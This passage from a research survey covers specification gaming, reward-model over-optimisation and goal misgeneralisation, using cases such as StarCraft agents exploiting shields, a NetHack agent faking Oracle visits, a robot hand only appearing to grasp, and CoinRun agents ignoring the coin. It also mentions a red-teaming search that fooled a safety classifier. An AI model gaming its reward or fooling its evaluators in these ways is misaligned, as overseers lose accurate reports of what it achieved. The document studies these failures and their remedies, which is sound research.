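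Clark and Amodei suggested three remedies. The agent could imitate people, nearly all of whom would try to finish the race. People could also rate the agent's attempts, and Clark and Amodei thought a very small amount of feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. Or the agent could train on many similar games and infer that racing games are usually about finishing. They warned that an agent trained this way, on games with only a small penalty for leaving the road, might treat leaving the road as unimportant where the stakes were higher. They did not test these remedies on CoastRunners in the post.

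### Points that can be earned again

Like the reappearing targets, *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) offered partial credit that an agent could collect repeatedly. The benchmark is a set of small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, with a separate agent controlling each unit of one army. The researchers cared about the share of battles won. By default, however, the agents also earned reward for damaging and killing enemy units, because it is hard to tell from a single result at the end of a battle which of many actions helped.

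Units of the game's Protoss race have shields that absorb damage before the units lose health, and the shields regenerate if nobody attacks for a while. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that instead of killing these units when they had the chance, the agents sometimes let the shields recover and then shot them down again.

If an enemy has 100 points of health and 50 of shield, and each point of damage earns one point of reward, killing it at once earns 150 points plus any bonus for the kill. If the agents remove the shield three times before the kill, letting it recharge in between, they earn 250 points plus the same bonus. The only drawbacks to waiting are that later rewards are discounted and that the agents might lose the battle or run out of time, which the benchmark counts as a defeat.

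This reward had the same kind of flaw as the bicycle's, because it counted damage to the enemy but not the enemy's recovery. A potential-based version would set Φ to minus the enemy's total health and shields. If the enemy regenerated 50 points of shield, the agents would then lose 50 points of reward, and removing the shield again would only restore those points.

Agents in a 2021 NetHack competition had a similar source of repeated reward. Researchers commonly train NetHack agents on the game's score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or goes deeper into the dungeon. Many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and killed monsters there. Going deeper would also have earned points, but the monsters there were stronger and more likely to kill the agent, which would have stopped it from scoring. Human players see the same score, but they also know that the goal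 is to retrieve the amulet.

Evolutionary algorithms that play video games by score have also found sources of points that they can use repeatedly. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) tested a simple evolutionary algorithm from the 1970s on eight Atari games. In each generation, the algorithm made 798 randomly altered copies of a neural network, let each play one game, and moved the network towards a weighted average of the best 50. In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms and is supposed to complete one level after another. One of the evolved players collected some points and then stopped trying to complete the level. Instead, it waited until an enemy was beside it, then jumped off the edge, and the enemy followed. The player lost a life, but killing the enemy earned enough points for an extra life, so it could repeat the process.

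The researchers had deliberately let each game continue after the player's first death so that evolution could find strategies that spanned several lives. It found one, but not the kind a designer would have intended. In another game, Alien, the best player picked up an item that made it invincible, then went to where enemies appeared to collect points for each new one. It could not detect when the invincibility ran out, an ordinary lack of skill that limited how far it could exploit the score.

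### The agent that watched the flowers

A designer can try to stop an agent from earning the same reward repeatedly by rewarding only what is new. Peter Whidden describes doing this in an account that Dharna and colleagues quote. He trained an RL agent to play Pokémon Red, in which a player may take tens of thousands of actions to reach a milestone such as defeating a gym leader. His program stored shrunken copies of the screens the agent had already seen and, at each step, compared the current screen with them. If none was similar enough, the agent earned a reward and the program stored the current screen too.

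This worked well at first, and the agent soon left its starting room. Then it stayed in one part of the first town, where the water and flowers were animated and people walked about. These moving elements kept combining into screens that the program counted as new.

If the water and the flowers each had 4 frames of animation and two passers-by could each stand in 20 places, one view could produce 4 × 4 × 20 × 20 = 6,400 different screens. The agent could also have seen new screens in the next town, but it had to find its way there first.

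Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined agent that looks for novelty and gets stuck in front of a television showing random static. Whidden fixed it by requiring a screen to differ more from the stored ones before it earned a reward. Small animations no longer qualified, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map.

The repair suited this game because a new place changes most of the screen, while a flower changes only a few pixels. It would work less well where an important event changed little of the screen, such as a key appearing in a corner. Dharna and colleagues consider giving the agent a list of the objects in view instead of raw pixels, so that every frame of the flowers would count as the same. They note that the agent might then find another endless source of novelty among the objects.

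### When the game itself is faulty

In all the cases so far, the games worked as intended. Targets were meant to reappear, shields to regenerate and flowers to move, but the researchers had chosen a score that rewarded the wrong use of these features. In other cases, the score was reasonable but the game or the software around it contained a fault, as the simulated physics did for Sims's swimmers.

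Chrabaszcz and colleagues found both kinds of failure in Q*bert. One of their evolved players completed the first level and then jumped from platform to platform, seemingly at random. The game did not advance to the second level. Instead, the platforms began to blink, and the player's score rose rapidly to nearly a million within the time allowed. The researchers did not know why this happened.

The exploit was unreliable. The researchers tested the same network in 30 games that differed only in how long the player stood still at the start, and it scored low in 22 of them. The average was 263,242 points, about what eight scores near a million and 22 low ones would give. Two other training runs of the same length averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points and evidently did not find the bug. Anyone who saw only the successful run's average might have concluded that the algorithm had become very good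 at Q*bert.

Points are a sensible measure of success in Q*bert, but the game awarded them when it should have moved on to the next level, so a better scoring rule would not necessarily have prevented the exploit. Rewarding the number of levels completed instead would have removed the incentive, as would fixing the program.

The StarCraft agents also exploited a fault unrelated to shields, which Jakob Foerster, who worked on the benchmark, described to Dharna and colleagues. In experiments without shaping rewards, the agents' rewards rose during training, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers watched the battles, they saw that the agents had learned to run out of the area in which the training software controlled them. StarCraft's built-in AI, a fairly competent player, then took over the units.

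This case matters because the reward was close to ideal. *StarCraft II* (2017), the paper that introduced the game's research environment, calls the result of a match "the real reward that we care about". The benchmark's option without shaping rewards likewise gives 1 point for a win and subtracts 1 for a loss. Removing the shaping rewards stopped agents from increasing their reward by damaging the same shield twice. It did not prevent the other failure, because the researchers also wanted the agents to do the fighting, and the result did not show who had controlled the units.

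The researchers changed what happened at the boundary so that the built-in AI could no longer intervene. They could instead have changed the reward, by penalising agents for leaving the area. Samvelyan and colleagues also restricted the built-in AI's control of individual units. A StarCraft unit normally returns fire automatically when attacked, so an agent could have won some fights by standing still. The benchmark therefore uses modified copies of the units that do nothing without an order.

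It is unclear which StarCraft exploit came first. Dharna and colleagues write that the agents broke the simulator after the researchers had dealt with the shields, but Foerster says the takeover happened in the first experiments without shaping. They may be describing different series of experiments.

### Minecraft items that nobody had made

A case from Minecraft involved both a reward for partial progress and a fault in the game. Some years after the hide-and-seek experiments, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI wanted an agent to obtain a diamond. This takes a human player around ten minutes and requires a series of tools, each needed to obtain the next. They trained a network to imitate people in online videos of the game, then improved it with RL, rewarding it for obtaining items along the way.

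Minecraft has a recipe book that shows how to make each item. A player who clicks on an item in the book and closes the inventory at the right moment can make the item appear in the inventory without crafting it. The item is useless, and the game does not record it as crafted, but the reward function counted it as obtained. The agent learned to collect the reward for a crafting table it didn't have, so it could not make the wooden pickaxe that came next.

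Correcting the glitch would have removed the exploit, and so would rewarding only items that the game recorded as crafted.

The failure did not occur when the researchers started from a network trained to imitate only the first few minutes of play. People make crafting tables and simple tools in those minutes, so this network already had a strong tendency to make them properly. They believe this tendency kept it from relying on the glitch until it could regularly reach the items with higher rewards. After that, the false table was a worse option, because an agent that relied on it lost all the later rewards.

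This fits the calculation for the boat, in which a small, immediate reward outweighs a larger one that is too distant or too unlikely to count for much. Whether an agent exploits a flaw can therefore depend on what it already knows how to do, even when the reward function and the game stay the same.

### Hallucinating the Oracle

Martin Klissarov and colleagues tried to give a NetHack agent better guidance than the game's score. Their method, Motif, trains a reward model to reproduce a language model's judgement of what looks like progress in the game. According to Dharna and colleagues, Klissarov's team tested whether the agent could reach the Oracle, a character several levels down in the dungeon, which earlier methods had often failed to do. The agent succeeded in 40 per cent of its attempts, a higher rate than any earlier method had achieved.

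The researchers found that the agent had never gone to see the Oracle. It stayed on the first level, where it searched for, killed and ate a monster called a yellow mold. Eating the mold makes a player hallucinate, and while this lasts, every monster appears on the screen as a randomly chosen monster that changes at each step. The task's reward function checked whether the symbol for the Oracle was next to the agent. A nearby monster often eventually looked like the Oracle, and the reward function recorded a success.

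Suppose the game chose among 400 kinds of monster with equal probability. A single monster beside the agent would look like the Oracle once in 400 steps on average, but would have a better than even chance of doing so at least once in 300 steps. The agent only had to survive and keep monsters close by, and did not need to control the hallucination.

The error was in the main reward, which was based on the monster's appearance on the screen instead of its identity in the game's internal state. The agent did not exploit a bug in the game, since hallucination is a normal rule of NetHack, or the language model's measure of progress. Potential-based shaping would not have prevented the exploit, because monsters that only looked like the Oracle earned the main reward.

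Earlier algorithms had trained on the same task without finding this exploit. Klissarov's team suspected that guidance from the language model had helped their agent explore more effectively and reach rarer parts of the game. If so, the shaping reward worked as intended, and the better exploration it produced exposed an existing error in the main reward.

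## Human judgement and learned rewards as the objective: the robot hand that only appeared to grasp

Anyone watching the CoastRunners boat circle its lagoon could see that it was not racing. Krakovna and colleagues point out that judging an outcome is often easier than specifying it in advance. This suggests replacing the hand-written objective with a person's judgement of whether the system has succeeded.

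A backflip is easy to recognise but hard to define. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) includes a reward formula that its researchers took two hours to write to make a simulated one-legged robot do a backflip. The formula multiplies the robot's backward roll by a factor that grows with its height, its backward slide and the work its joints do. It produced a flip, but the researchers considered it less elegant than the one the robot learned from about 900 human judgements, which took less than an hour to collect.

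### From pairs of clips to a reward

A person cannot score every step an RL agent takes, because training can require thousands of hours of experience. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) therefore trained a second network, a reward model, to predict the person's judgements and used its predictions as the reward.

Three processes run at the same time. As the agent acts, an RL algorithm adjusts its policy to increase the predicted reward. The program picks pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behaviour, and a person says which clip is better, or that the two are equally good or can't be compared. The program also refits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.

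To fit the model, the researchers assumed that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

where R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards added up over each clip. If R₁ is 2 points higher than R₂, the model predicts an 88 per cent chance that the person will choose clip 1. If the person chooses clip 2, the fitting procedure lowers the predicted reward for what happened in clip 1 and raises it for what happened in clip 2. Elo ratings in chess work in a similar way, with the difference between two ratings giving the chance that one player beats the other. Christiano's team also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, so that a few slips would not distort the model.

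On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 comparisons were enough to nearly match an agent trained on the true reward. The results on Atari games were more mixed. With 5,500 human comparisons, the Q*bert agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, an agent trained on human feedback beat one trained on the game's score with the same kind of RL algorithm. An agent exploring at random rarely overtakes another car, but people preferred clips in which it got any closer to doing so, in effect providing a shaping reward that nobody had to write by hand. People could also teach goals that the score did not reward, such as driving level with the other cars instead of passing them.

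The researchers had to keep collecting comparisons throughout training. When they collected them all at the start, the agent in the table-tennis game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. The labels in this test came from the game's true score, so human error did not cause the failure. The reward model had learned only from the agent's early, unskilled play, and its predictions captured only part of what mattered later.

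### The hand in front of the camera

In another task, a simulated robot hand had to grasp an object while people judged it on video. OpenAI reports that the hand instead moved between the camera and the object, which looked like a successful grasp.

A single viewpoint allows this because a camera records the direction of a point but not its distance. A point at sideways distance X and depth Z appears in the image at a position proportional to X/Z, so a fingertip 10 centimetres to the side and 1 metre away appears at the same spot as the edge of a ball 20 centimetres to the side and 2 metres away. Fingers that hover halfway to the ball can cover its edges just as closed fingers would. Hovering is also much easier to learn than closing several joints around an object and holding on. If people rate the two alike, RL will probably find hovering first, and learning to grasp would then earn little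 extra reward.

The researchers added thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. A second camera at the side would presumably have worked too, because it would have shown the gap between the hand and the object. Neither change would show how firmly the hand was gripping. Christiano and colleagues removed a penalty for large joint forces from their other robot tasks for a similar reason, because a person watching a video cannot see the forces. Training on such judgements does not push an agent to limit anything the video leaves out.

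OpenAI describes the hand in a short paragraph and an animation, and gives no figures for how often this happened. The example still shows that a reward model can predict people's judgements perfectly and reward the wrong behaviour, because the judgements were mistaken. In Pong, the labels were correct but the reward model generalised badly. Krakovna and colleagues suggest more feedback as a way to correct errors in a reward model. That would help in Pong, but for the hand, more comparisons from the same camera would only have reinforced the reward for hovering.

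### Measuring the rise and fall

Researchers later applied the method to language models. In *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, for example, people compared two summaries of a text instead of two clips. The reward model is a proxy for human judgement, and training can keep raising the score it gives after the answers have started to get worse, which is called over-optimisation.

Measuring overoptimisation with people would take an enormous number of judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), in place of human judges. They used its scores to label the preferred answer in each of 100,000 pairs. They trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of these labels, kept the rest for testing, and then optimised a language model against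 each proxy. Because the gold model took little compute to run, they could check the "real" score at every stage.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a question and the proxy picks its favourite. In RL, the proxy's score changes the language model itself. To measure how far either method had moved from the starting policy π₀, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

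K = average of log(π(answer) / π₀(answer))

The average is over answers from the optimised policy π, and K is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n. The researchers set d = √K and found that these formulas fitted the gold score, measured relative to the start:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

RL: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α determines the gain from optimisation, and β determines how strongly over-optimisation reduces that gain. Both depend on the reward model. The RL formula cannot be right very close to the start of optimisation, because its slope there is infinite.

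Setting the slope to zero gives the peak. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the gold score is highest at

d = α / 2β, where R = α² / 4β

The score is back to its starting value at d = α/β, twice that distance. For RL, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak is at

d = exp(α/β − 1), where R = β exp(α/β − 1)

and the whole gain has gone at e ≈ 2.7 times that distance.

Take best-of-n with the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.25. The peak is at d = 2.

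| Answers to choose from (n) | KL divergence K | Distance d | Gold score R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The first ten answers bring most of the benefit, and generating 60,000 gives a worse result than stopping at ten. With a better reward model (β = 0.125), the gold score would peak at 2 when d = 4, but reaching that peak would take about 24 million answers.

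Gao's team chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still predicted the gold score well. This makes it more convincing than a curve fitted afterwards. The formulas describe averages, however, and scores on single questions are much less regular. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer the proxy scored highest out of 10 was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. The highest out of 100 was about a tornado, and the gold score fell to −0.34. The highest out of 30,000 was a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model is itself only a model of human judgement, and most people would presumably prefer the sponge.

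### What postpones the fall

Larger proxy models did better in these experiments. As they grew, β fell smoothly for both methods, so the peak rose and moved further away. More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size were barely better than chance.

A larger language model did not over-optimise sooner. The 6-billion-parameter model gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter model because it started from better answers, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance. This is mildly reassuring, since one might expect a more capable policy to exploit a flawed reward faster. But the result comes from only two model sizes, both small by current standards, and Gao and colleagues warn that the pattern might not hold for models able to manipulate the reward model deliberately.

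A common safeguard subtracts from the reward a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. In this set-up, the penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping the training early. It limited the damage but did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. The researchers suspected that this result was sensitive to their settings.

Collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the reward model, which worked in Pong, looks more promising. Suppose the researchers divide a run of total distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model for each, with the same α and β. Each stage then contributes (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the stages add up to

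R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the gold score. With invented values of α = 0.3 and β = 0.1, a single RL run peaks at d ≈ 7.4 with a gold score of 0.74. Four stages covering the same distance would score about 1.76. Gao's team derived this gain but did not test it, and it cannot keep growing as stages are added, because the formula fails for very short stages.

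As of September 2026, it is still unclear how far additional comparisons delay the fall. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) treats the 2022 experiment as the closest earlier measurement and notes that it found no explicit law for the number of comparisons. The evidence that bigger reward models delay the fall is therefore stronger than any forecast of how many more comparisons would be needed to delay it. Leaving out the reward model does not remove the problem either. In 2024 experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, which the 2026 paper cites, the score rose and fell in the same way when a language model learned directly from comparisons.

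The gold model defines the right answer, so the experiment measures errors in predicting judgements but not errors in the judgements themselves. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work and cite the robot hand as an example of the errors they left out.

### Every story became a wedding party

Over-optimisation can be obvious to any reader. According to Dharna and colleagues, Paul Christiano's team at OpenAI accidentally trained a GPT language model for too long against a reward model for positive sentiment. The language model then steered every story to a wedding party, whatever the opening. The transition usually made sense, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding.

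Christiano's explanation is that the reward model scored only the sentiment of the continuation, and that a weak sentiment model is probably more confident about weddings than about other happy events. Suppose it gave a wedding 0.99 and a recovery from illness 0.97. No reader would care about the difference, but RL keeps strengthening whatever scores highest. Because the score ignored how well the continuation suited the opening, the same ending scored highest for every story.

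*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a 2022 post by the pseudonymous writer Janus, made the case public. The underlying tests covered only openings from fiction. The post also describes a summarising model that OpenAI had over-optimised against human judgements of quality. Its summaries followed one template and included misspellings such as "postponees".

However, repetitive writing does not prove that a reward was over-optimised. Janus first blamed human-feedback RL for similar habits in text-davinci-002, a public OpenAI model, then added a correction because several credible sources said that OpenAI had not trained it that way.

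### When another program supplies the score

Other learned systems can replace the human judge, with similar results. *Generating a Diversity of Challenging Programming Puzzles with Autotelic Generative Models* (Pourcel, Colas and colleagues, 2023) describes ACES, a system that uses one language model to write programming puzzles and another to label the skills each puzzle requires. ACES stores the puzzles in an archive with a cell for each combination of skills, much like the grid that held the six-legged robot's gaits. It repeatedly picks a combination, gives the generator some puzzles from nearby cells as examples, and prompts it for a new puzzle that requires the chosen skills.

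In early experiments the generator wrote simple, generic puzzles and listed the requested skills in the description, whether or not the puzzle needed them. The labelling model then labelled the puzzles with the listed skills. This placed the mislabelled puzzles in rarely filled parts of the archive, from which ACES often drew its examples, so the generator copied the misleading descriptions in later puzzles. The generator's weights never changed, and selection happened through the archive, as in an evolutionary algorithm.

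Pourcel and colleagues addressed this by having a language model write the description separately, without seeing which skills the generator had been asked for. They claim only that this "mitigates" the problem.

The researchers measured difficulty more directly, by letting another language model attempt each puzzle 50 times. Fewer successes meant a higher score, and the system discarded puzzles the model never solved. This measure still has a loophole, which they identified but never saw the generator use. A puzzle could accept any answer at random one time in 50. It would then score about 98 out of 100 for difficulty and have a 64 per cent chance of being solved at least once, which would keep it in the archive.

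A safety classifier failed in much the same way in Rainbow Teaming, a project that evolved prompts to make a language model give unsafe answers. Mikayel Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the search scored each prompt by how likely the classifier thought the answer was to be unsafe. It found prompts so strange that the classifier labelled safe answers as unsafe, and these prompts filled the archive. The team switched to a more robust judge, which compared answers instead of scoring them one at a time.

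The score can also come from a comparison between two agents. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, wanted to generate training levels that were hard but possible. A generator rewarded only for making an agent fail would build mazes with no way out. Their method, PAIRED, adds a second agent, the antagonist, and rewards the generator with

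antagonist's score − protagonist's score

The protagonist is the agent the researchers want to train. An impossible maze gives the generator no reward, because both agents fail. A maze that only the antagonist can solve gives it a large reward, and gives the protagonist something to learn. Protagonists trained this way solved an unfamiliar labyrinth in 40 per cent of trials, compared with 10 per cent for agents trained by a generator that only made them fail, and none for agents trained on random layouts.

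The difference in scores measures skill only if both agents face the same conditions. In the maze task they do, because the generator finishes the maze before either agent enters it. Dharna and colleagues describe a robotics version in which the generator could change the resistance of a robot's joints while the robot was moving. The generator appeared to apply stronger forces to the protagonist and make the task easier for the antagonist. If two equally skilled agents would both score 0.5 under the same forces, the antagonist might then score 0.9 and the protagonist 0.1, and the generator would earn 0.8 instead of zero.

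The two agents may have begun to move differently, allowing the generator to tell from the robot's position which one was controlling it. The antagonist shared the generator's reward, so it could also have learned to return to positions that made it recognisable.

The 2020 paper also reports a robotics experiment, with a hopping robot and forces that could vary at every step, but in that experiment PAIRED produced more robust agents than the alternative. The two accounts may describe different experiments. If the generator did respond to the robot's movements, making it choose the whole sequence of forces before either agent started would have prevented it from favouring one of them.

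## The agent that ran past the coin: wrong goals learned from correct rewards

The robot hand failed because people rewarded something that only looked like grasping. In CoinRun, a platform game that researchers use to test how RL agents cope with unfamiliar levels, the reward matched what the designers wanted, which was for the player to touch a coin. The player starts at the left of a level, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns 10 points for touching the coin. Nothing else earns points.

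In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022, first released in 2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels. Every level had a coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers moved the coin to a random accessible place, the agents still avoided the monsters and obstacles, but they usually ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

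### Why training could not separate the goals

Seeking the coin and running to the right earned the same 10 points in every training level, so the reward could not favour either goal, as with the cleaning robot and its red bin. The goals "reach the wall" and "obtain reward" fit the training levels equally well. The possibility that a system learns "obtain reward" matters more for language models.

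*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) includes a proof that this kind of failure is possible in general. Suppose the right goal and a wrong goal have the same best policies in every training situation, but in some new situation the best policies for the wrong goal do very badly by the right one. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly then also does as well as possible by the right goal throughout training. If every capable agent that does this is a possible result of training, this agent is too. The proof doesn't show that the failure is likely.

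The goal an agent learns depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of its network and learning algorithm to find some solutions more easily than others. Langosco's team expect agents to favour goals that rely on simple features or give frequent signs of progress. "Go right" does both, because the direction is the same in every level and the agent can make progress from the first step.

The 100,000 levels had different layouts and obstacles, which taught the agents to handle new layouts. But the coin was always at the end, so this variety did not help them identify the coin as the goal.

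### Coins collected by accident

An agent that ignores the coin will still touch it whenever it is in the way. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It got the coin in 59.13 per cent of them. This figure alone doesn't show that the agent had partly learned to seek coins, because a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got the coin in 55.50 per cent of levels.

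The agent could therefore have achieved nearly all of its apparent success without seeking coins. The remaining 3.63 percentage points are weak evidence that it sought them, because the trained agent was also better at avoiding monsters and lava, so it presumably got further and passed more coins. Armstrong's team also watched it play, and in one level it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

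A fairer comparison keeps the agent the same and changes only the coin. Shah and colleagues retrained a CoinRun agent and found that it earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible as when it was visible. Langosco's agents missed a visible coin less often than they would have missed an invisible one, so the coin may have had some influence on them. In both cases the raw success rate was a poor guide to the goal, and the researchers learned more by changing the coin and checking whether the agent's behaviour changed.

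### Mazes, keys and monsters

Langosco's team produced similar failures in three other environments. In one, a mouse trained in mazes with cheese always in the top-right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese at varying positions in a larger region around the corner, so that going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese. The agents improved but kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

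In another maze the target was a yellow diagonal line, placed at random. The researchers then gave the agent a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, and it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. This is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to follow shape rather than colour. The agent could not have learned from its training which they wanted, and a person given the same examples might have chosen the gem too.

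The third environment had keys and chests. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and opening one used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth collecting. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, but the agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, displayed in the corner of the screen.

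Shah's team found that running an agent for longer could have the same effect. Their agent earned a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, each of which destroyed one monster. It trained in episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were almost always present, so shields were valuable. In episodes of 200 steps, it often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting useless shields at the expense of apples. Agents trained in episodes of 100 steps had experienced periods without monsters and did not have this problem.

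Unlike the CoinRun levels, these short episodes contained evidence about the right goal, because apples earned reward and shields never did. But an excessive preference for shields reduced the agent's reward very little over 25 steps, so training did not remove it. An agent can therefore learn the wrong goal even when the right one earns slightly more reward.

The failure can also occur without RL. Shah's team gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it had to ask for two unknown numbers before evaluating an expression. When they gave it 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was before answering. They set up most of the cases in their paper to produce this kind of failure, and acknowledge that these cases give little indication of how common it is.

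### Wrong goals and lost competence

One of Shah's examples, which was not set up in this way, shows the difference between a wrong goal and lost competence in a single agent. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an unknown order, and during training it learned to follow an expert program that knew the order. When the researchers replaced the expert with a program that always chose a wrong order, the agent followed that program too, and could still find its way around obstacles. It did far worse than an agent moving at random, even though it could observe its own reward falling. When the researchers instead turned its view upside down, it could no longer find its way around obstacles and got stuck near the top of the map.

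The Go program KataGo, which is stronger than any human player, has lost competence in a more surprising way. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained programs to beat it. Their most effective program lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then surrounds the ring KataGo has formed. KataGo does not defend the ring until it is too late to save it. The attacking program otherwise plays poorly, and human amateurs can beat it.

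KataGo's designers wanted it to win, and nothing in these games suggests that it was pursuing a different goal. It misjudged whether its stones were safe, so better judgement of ring-shaped groups would make it win more of these games. Better jumping, however, would only take the CoinRun agent past the coin more reliably.

Langosco's team turned the distinction into a formal test, which compares two explanations of the path τ that a policy takes. On one explanation the policy is an "agent" pursuing some goal R. On the other it is a "device", a fixed rule d that assigns an action to each thing it can observe. The two probabilities of the path are

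p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) · η(d)

where η is the weight given to each goal or rule before seeing the path. A policy has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and p_agent is on average higher than p_device.

They tried this on paths they had generated themselves in a 20 × 20 grid. For paths that led directly to where the goal used to be, the agent explanation was about 8 million times as probable as the device explanation. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route, the test gave only a 7 per cent probability that an agent had produced them. The definition therefore works in a simple case, but the researchers concede that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments and that sensible weights for all the possible goals are hard to choose.

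Shah's definition is less exact but easier to apply. The system must behave consistently with some other goal that fitted the training, and it must still have the abilities needed for the intended task in the new situation. Shah's team count an ability as present if a little extra training or a better prompt would bring it out. The definition excludes KataGo's defeats unless its play in those games serves some other goal, and no one has suggested one.

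### A goal or a habit?

One could object that "goal" is too strong a word for what the CoinRun agent learned. Perhaps it only acquired a habit of moving right, which people interpret as wanting to reach the end of the level.

One of Langosco's experiments gives this objection some support. The agents had two parts, a policy that chose actions and a "critic" that estimated future reward during training. The critic gave its highest estimates near the end wall, whether or not the coin was there. The researchers then made the wall permeable. If the policy's goal had been to reach the wall, the agent should have stopped there. In all 114 cases in which it reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. "Reach the end of the level" was therefore the wrong description of its goal. "Keep moving right" fits the behaviour better, and that goal is very close to a habit.

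Shah's team anticipate the objection to the word "goal" by stating that their definition does not require the system to represent a goal internally or to want anything. They use the word to describe what the system reliably achieves. That answers the objection, but the description may not hold in the next new situation, as the permeable wall shows.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of Langosco's maze agents, trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5 × 5 region. In about 5,000 test mazes where the routes to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverged, the agent reached the cheese 71 per cent of the time. Three distances, including how far the cheese was from the point where the routes split, predicted its choice with 82 per cent accuracy. The agent seemed to have two goals, and it was more likely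 to pursue the cheese when the cheese was nearby.

Mini's team found that 11 of the 128 channels about halfway through the network tracked the location of the cheese. Each channel is a grid of numbers that roughly correspond to positions in the maze. The team replaced the values in these 11 channels with values from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the agent's preferred move at the split changed in 40 per cent of cases. If it was in the same place, the move changed in only 11 per cent. Setting a single number in one channel to a high value often sent the agent to the corresponding part of the maze.

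If the agent had only learned to move up and right, researchers could not have steered it by moving a marker for the cheese inside its network. But editing all 11 channels gave them only partial control. Moving the actual cheese had a stronger effect, so other parts of the network must also have tracked it.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether learned preferences are consistent. They trained 108 agents to seek objects with a particular shape and colour. Most of the agents were trained to seek first one object and then another. They then put pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which object each agent reached first. For each agent, they used three quarters of the pairs to give every object a score, like a chess rating. In 89.73 per cent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the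 agent reached first more often, although nothing in training had rewarded consistent choices.

Early goals also persisted. A simplified version of the model Brown and Young fitted to their data shows how this can happen. Suppose an object's value to the agent is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, and training raises both equally until the target object is worth 4.

| | Red | Black | Cross | Value of a red cross | Value of a black cross |
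|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on red crosses | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| After further training on black crosses | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

The black cross starts the second stage with a value of 2, so training has to add only 2 more, shared between "black" and "cross". The share added to "cross" also makes the red cross more valuable. The agent would choose a red cross over a black one about 73 per cent of the time, although it had most recently trained to seek black ones.

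In the actual experiments, shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of Langosco's result with the yellow gem, so a bias found in one set-up may not hold in another. Brown and Young used one type of network and one training run for each sequence of goals. Their results also fit a modest reading of "goal", since an agent simply attracted to crosses and red things would make consistent choices too. The objection is right that these agents need not have anything like a human intention, but a description that predicts nine out of ten choices in new mazes is more than an explanation made up after the fact.

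### What reduces the failure, and what it costs

The most direct remedy is to train in situations where the right and wrong goals lead to different rewards. When Langosco's team placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels, the agents missed it much less often in the test. It is surprising that so few levels helped, because an agent that always ran right would have lost only about 1 per cent of its reward in training, assuming it still touched just over half of the misplaced coins by accident, as in Armstrong's test.

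Shah's team instead varied the coin's position within the last fifth of each level. In the test, agents trained this way went for the coin wherever it was, even in parts of the level where they had never seen one. Training therefore only had to make "go to the end" an unreliable way of getting the coin, without covering every position.

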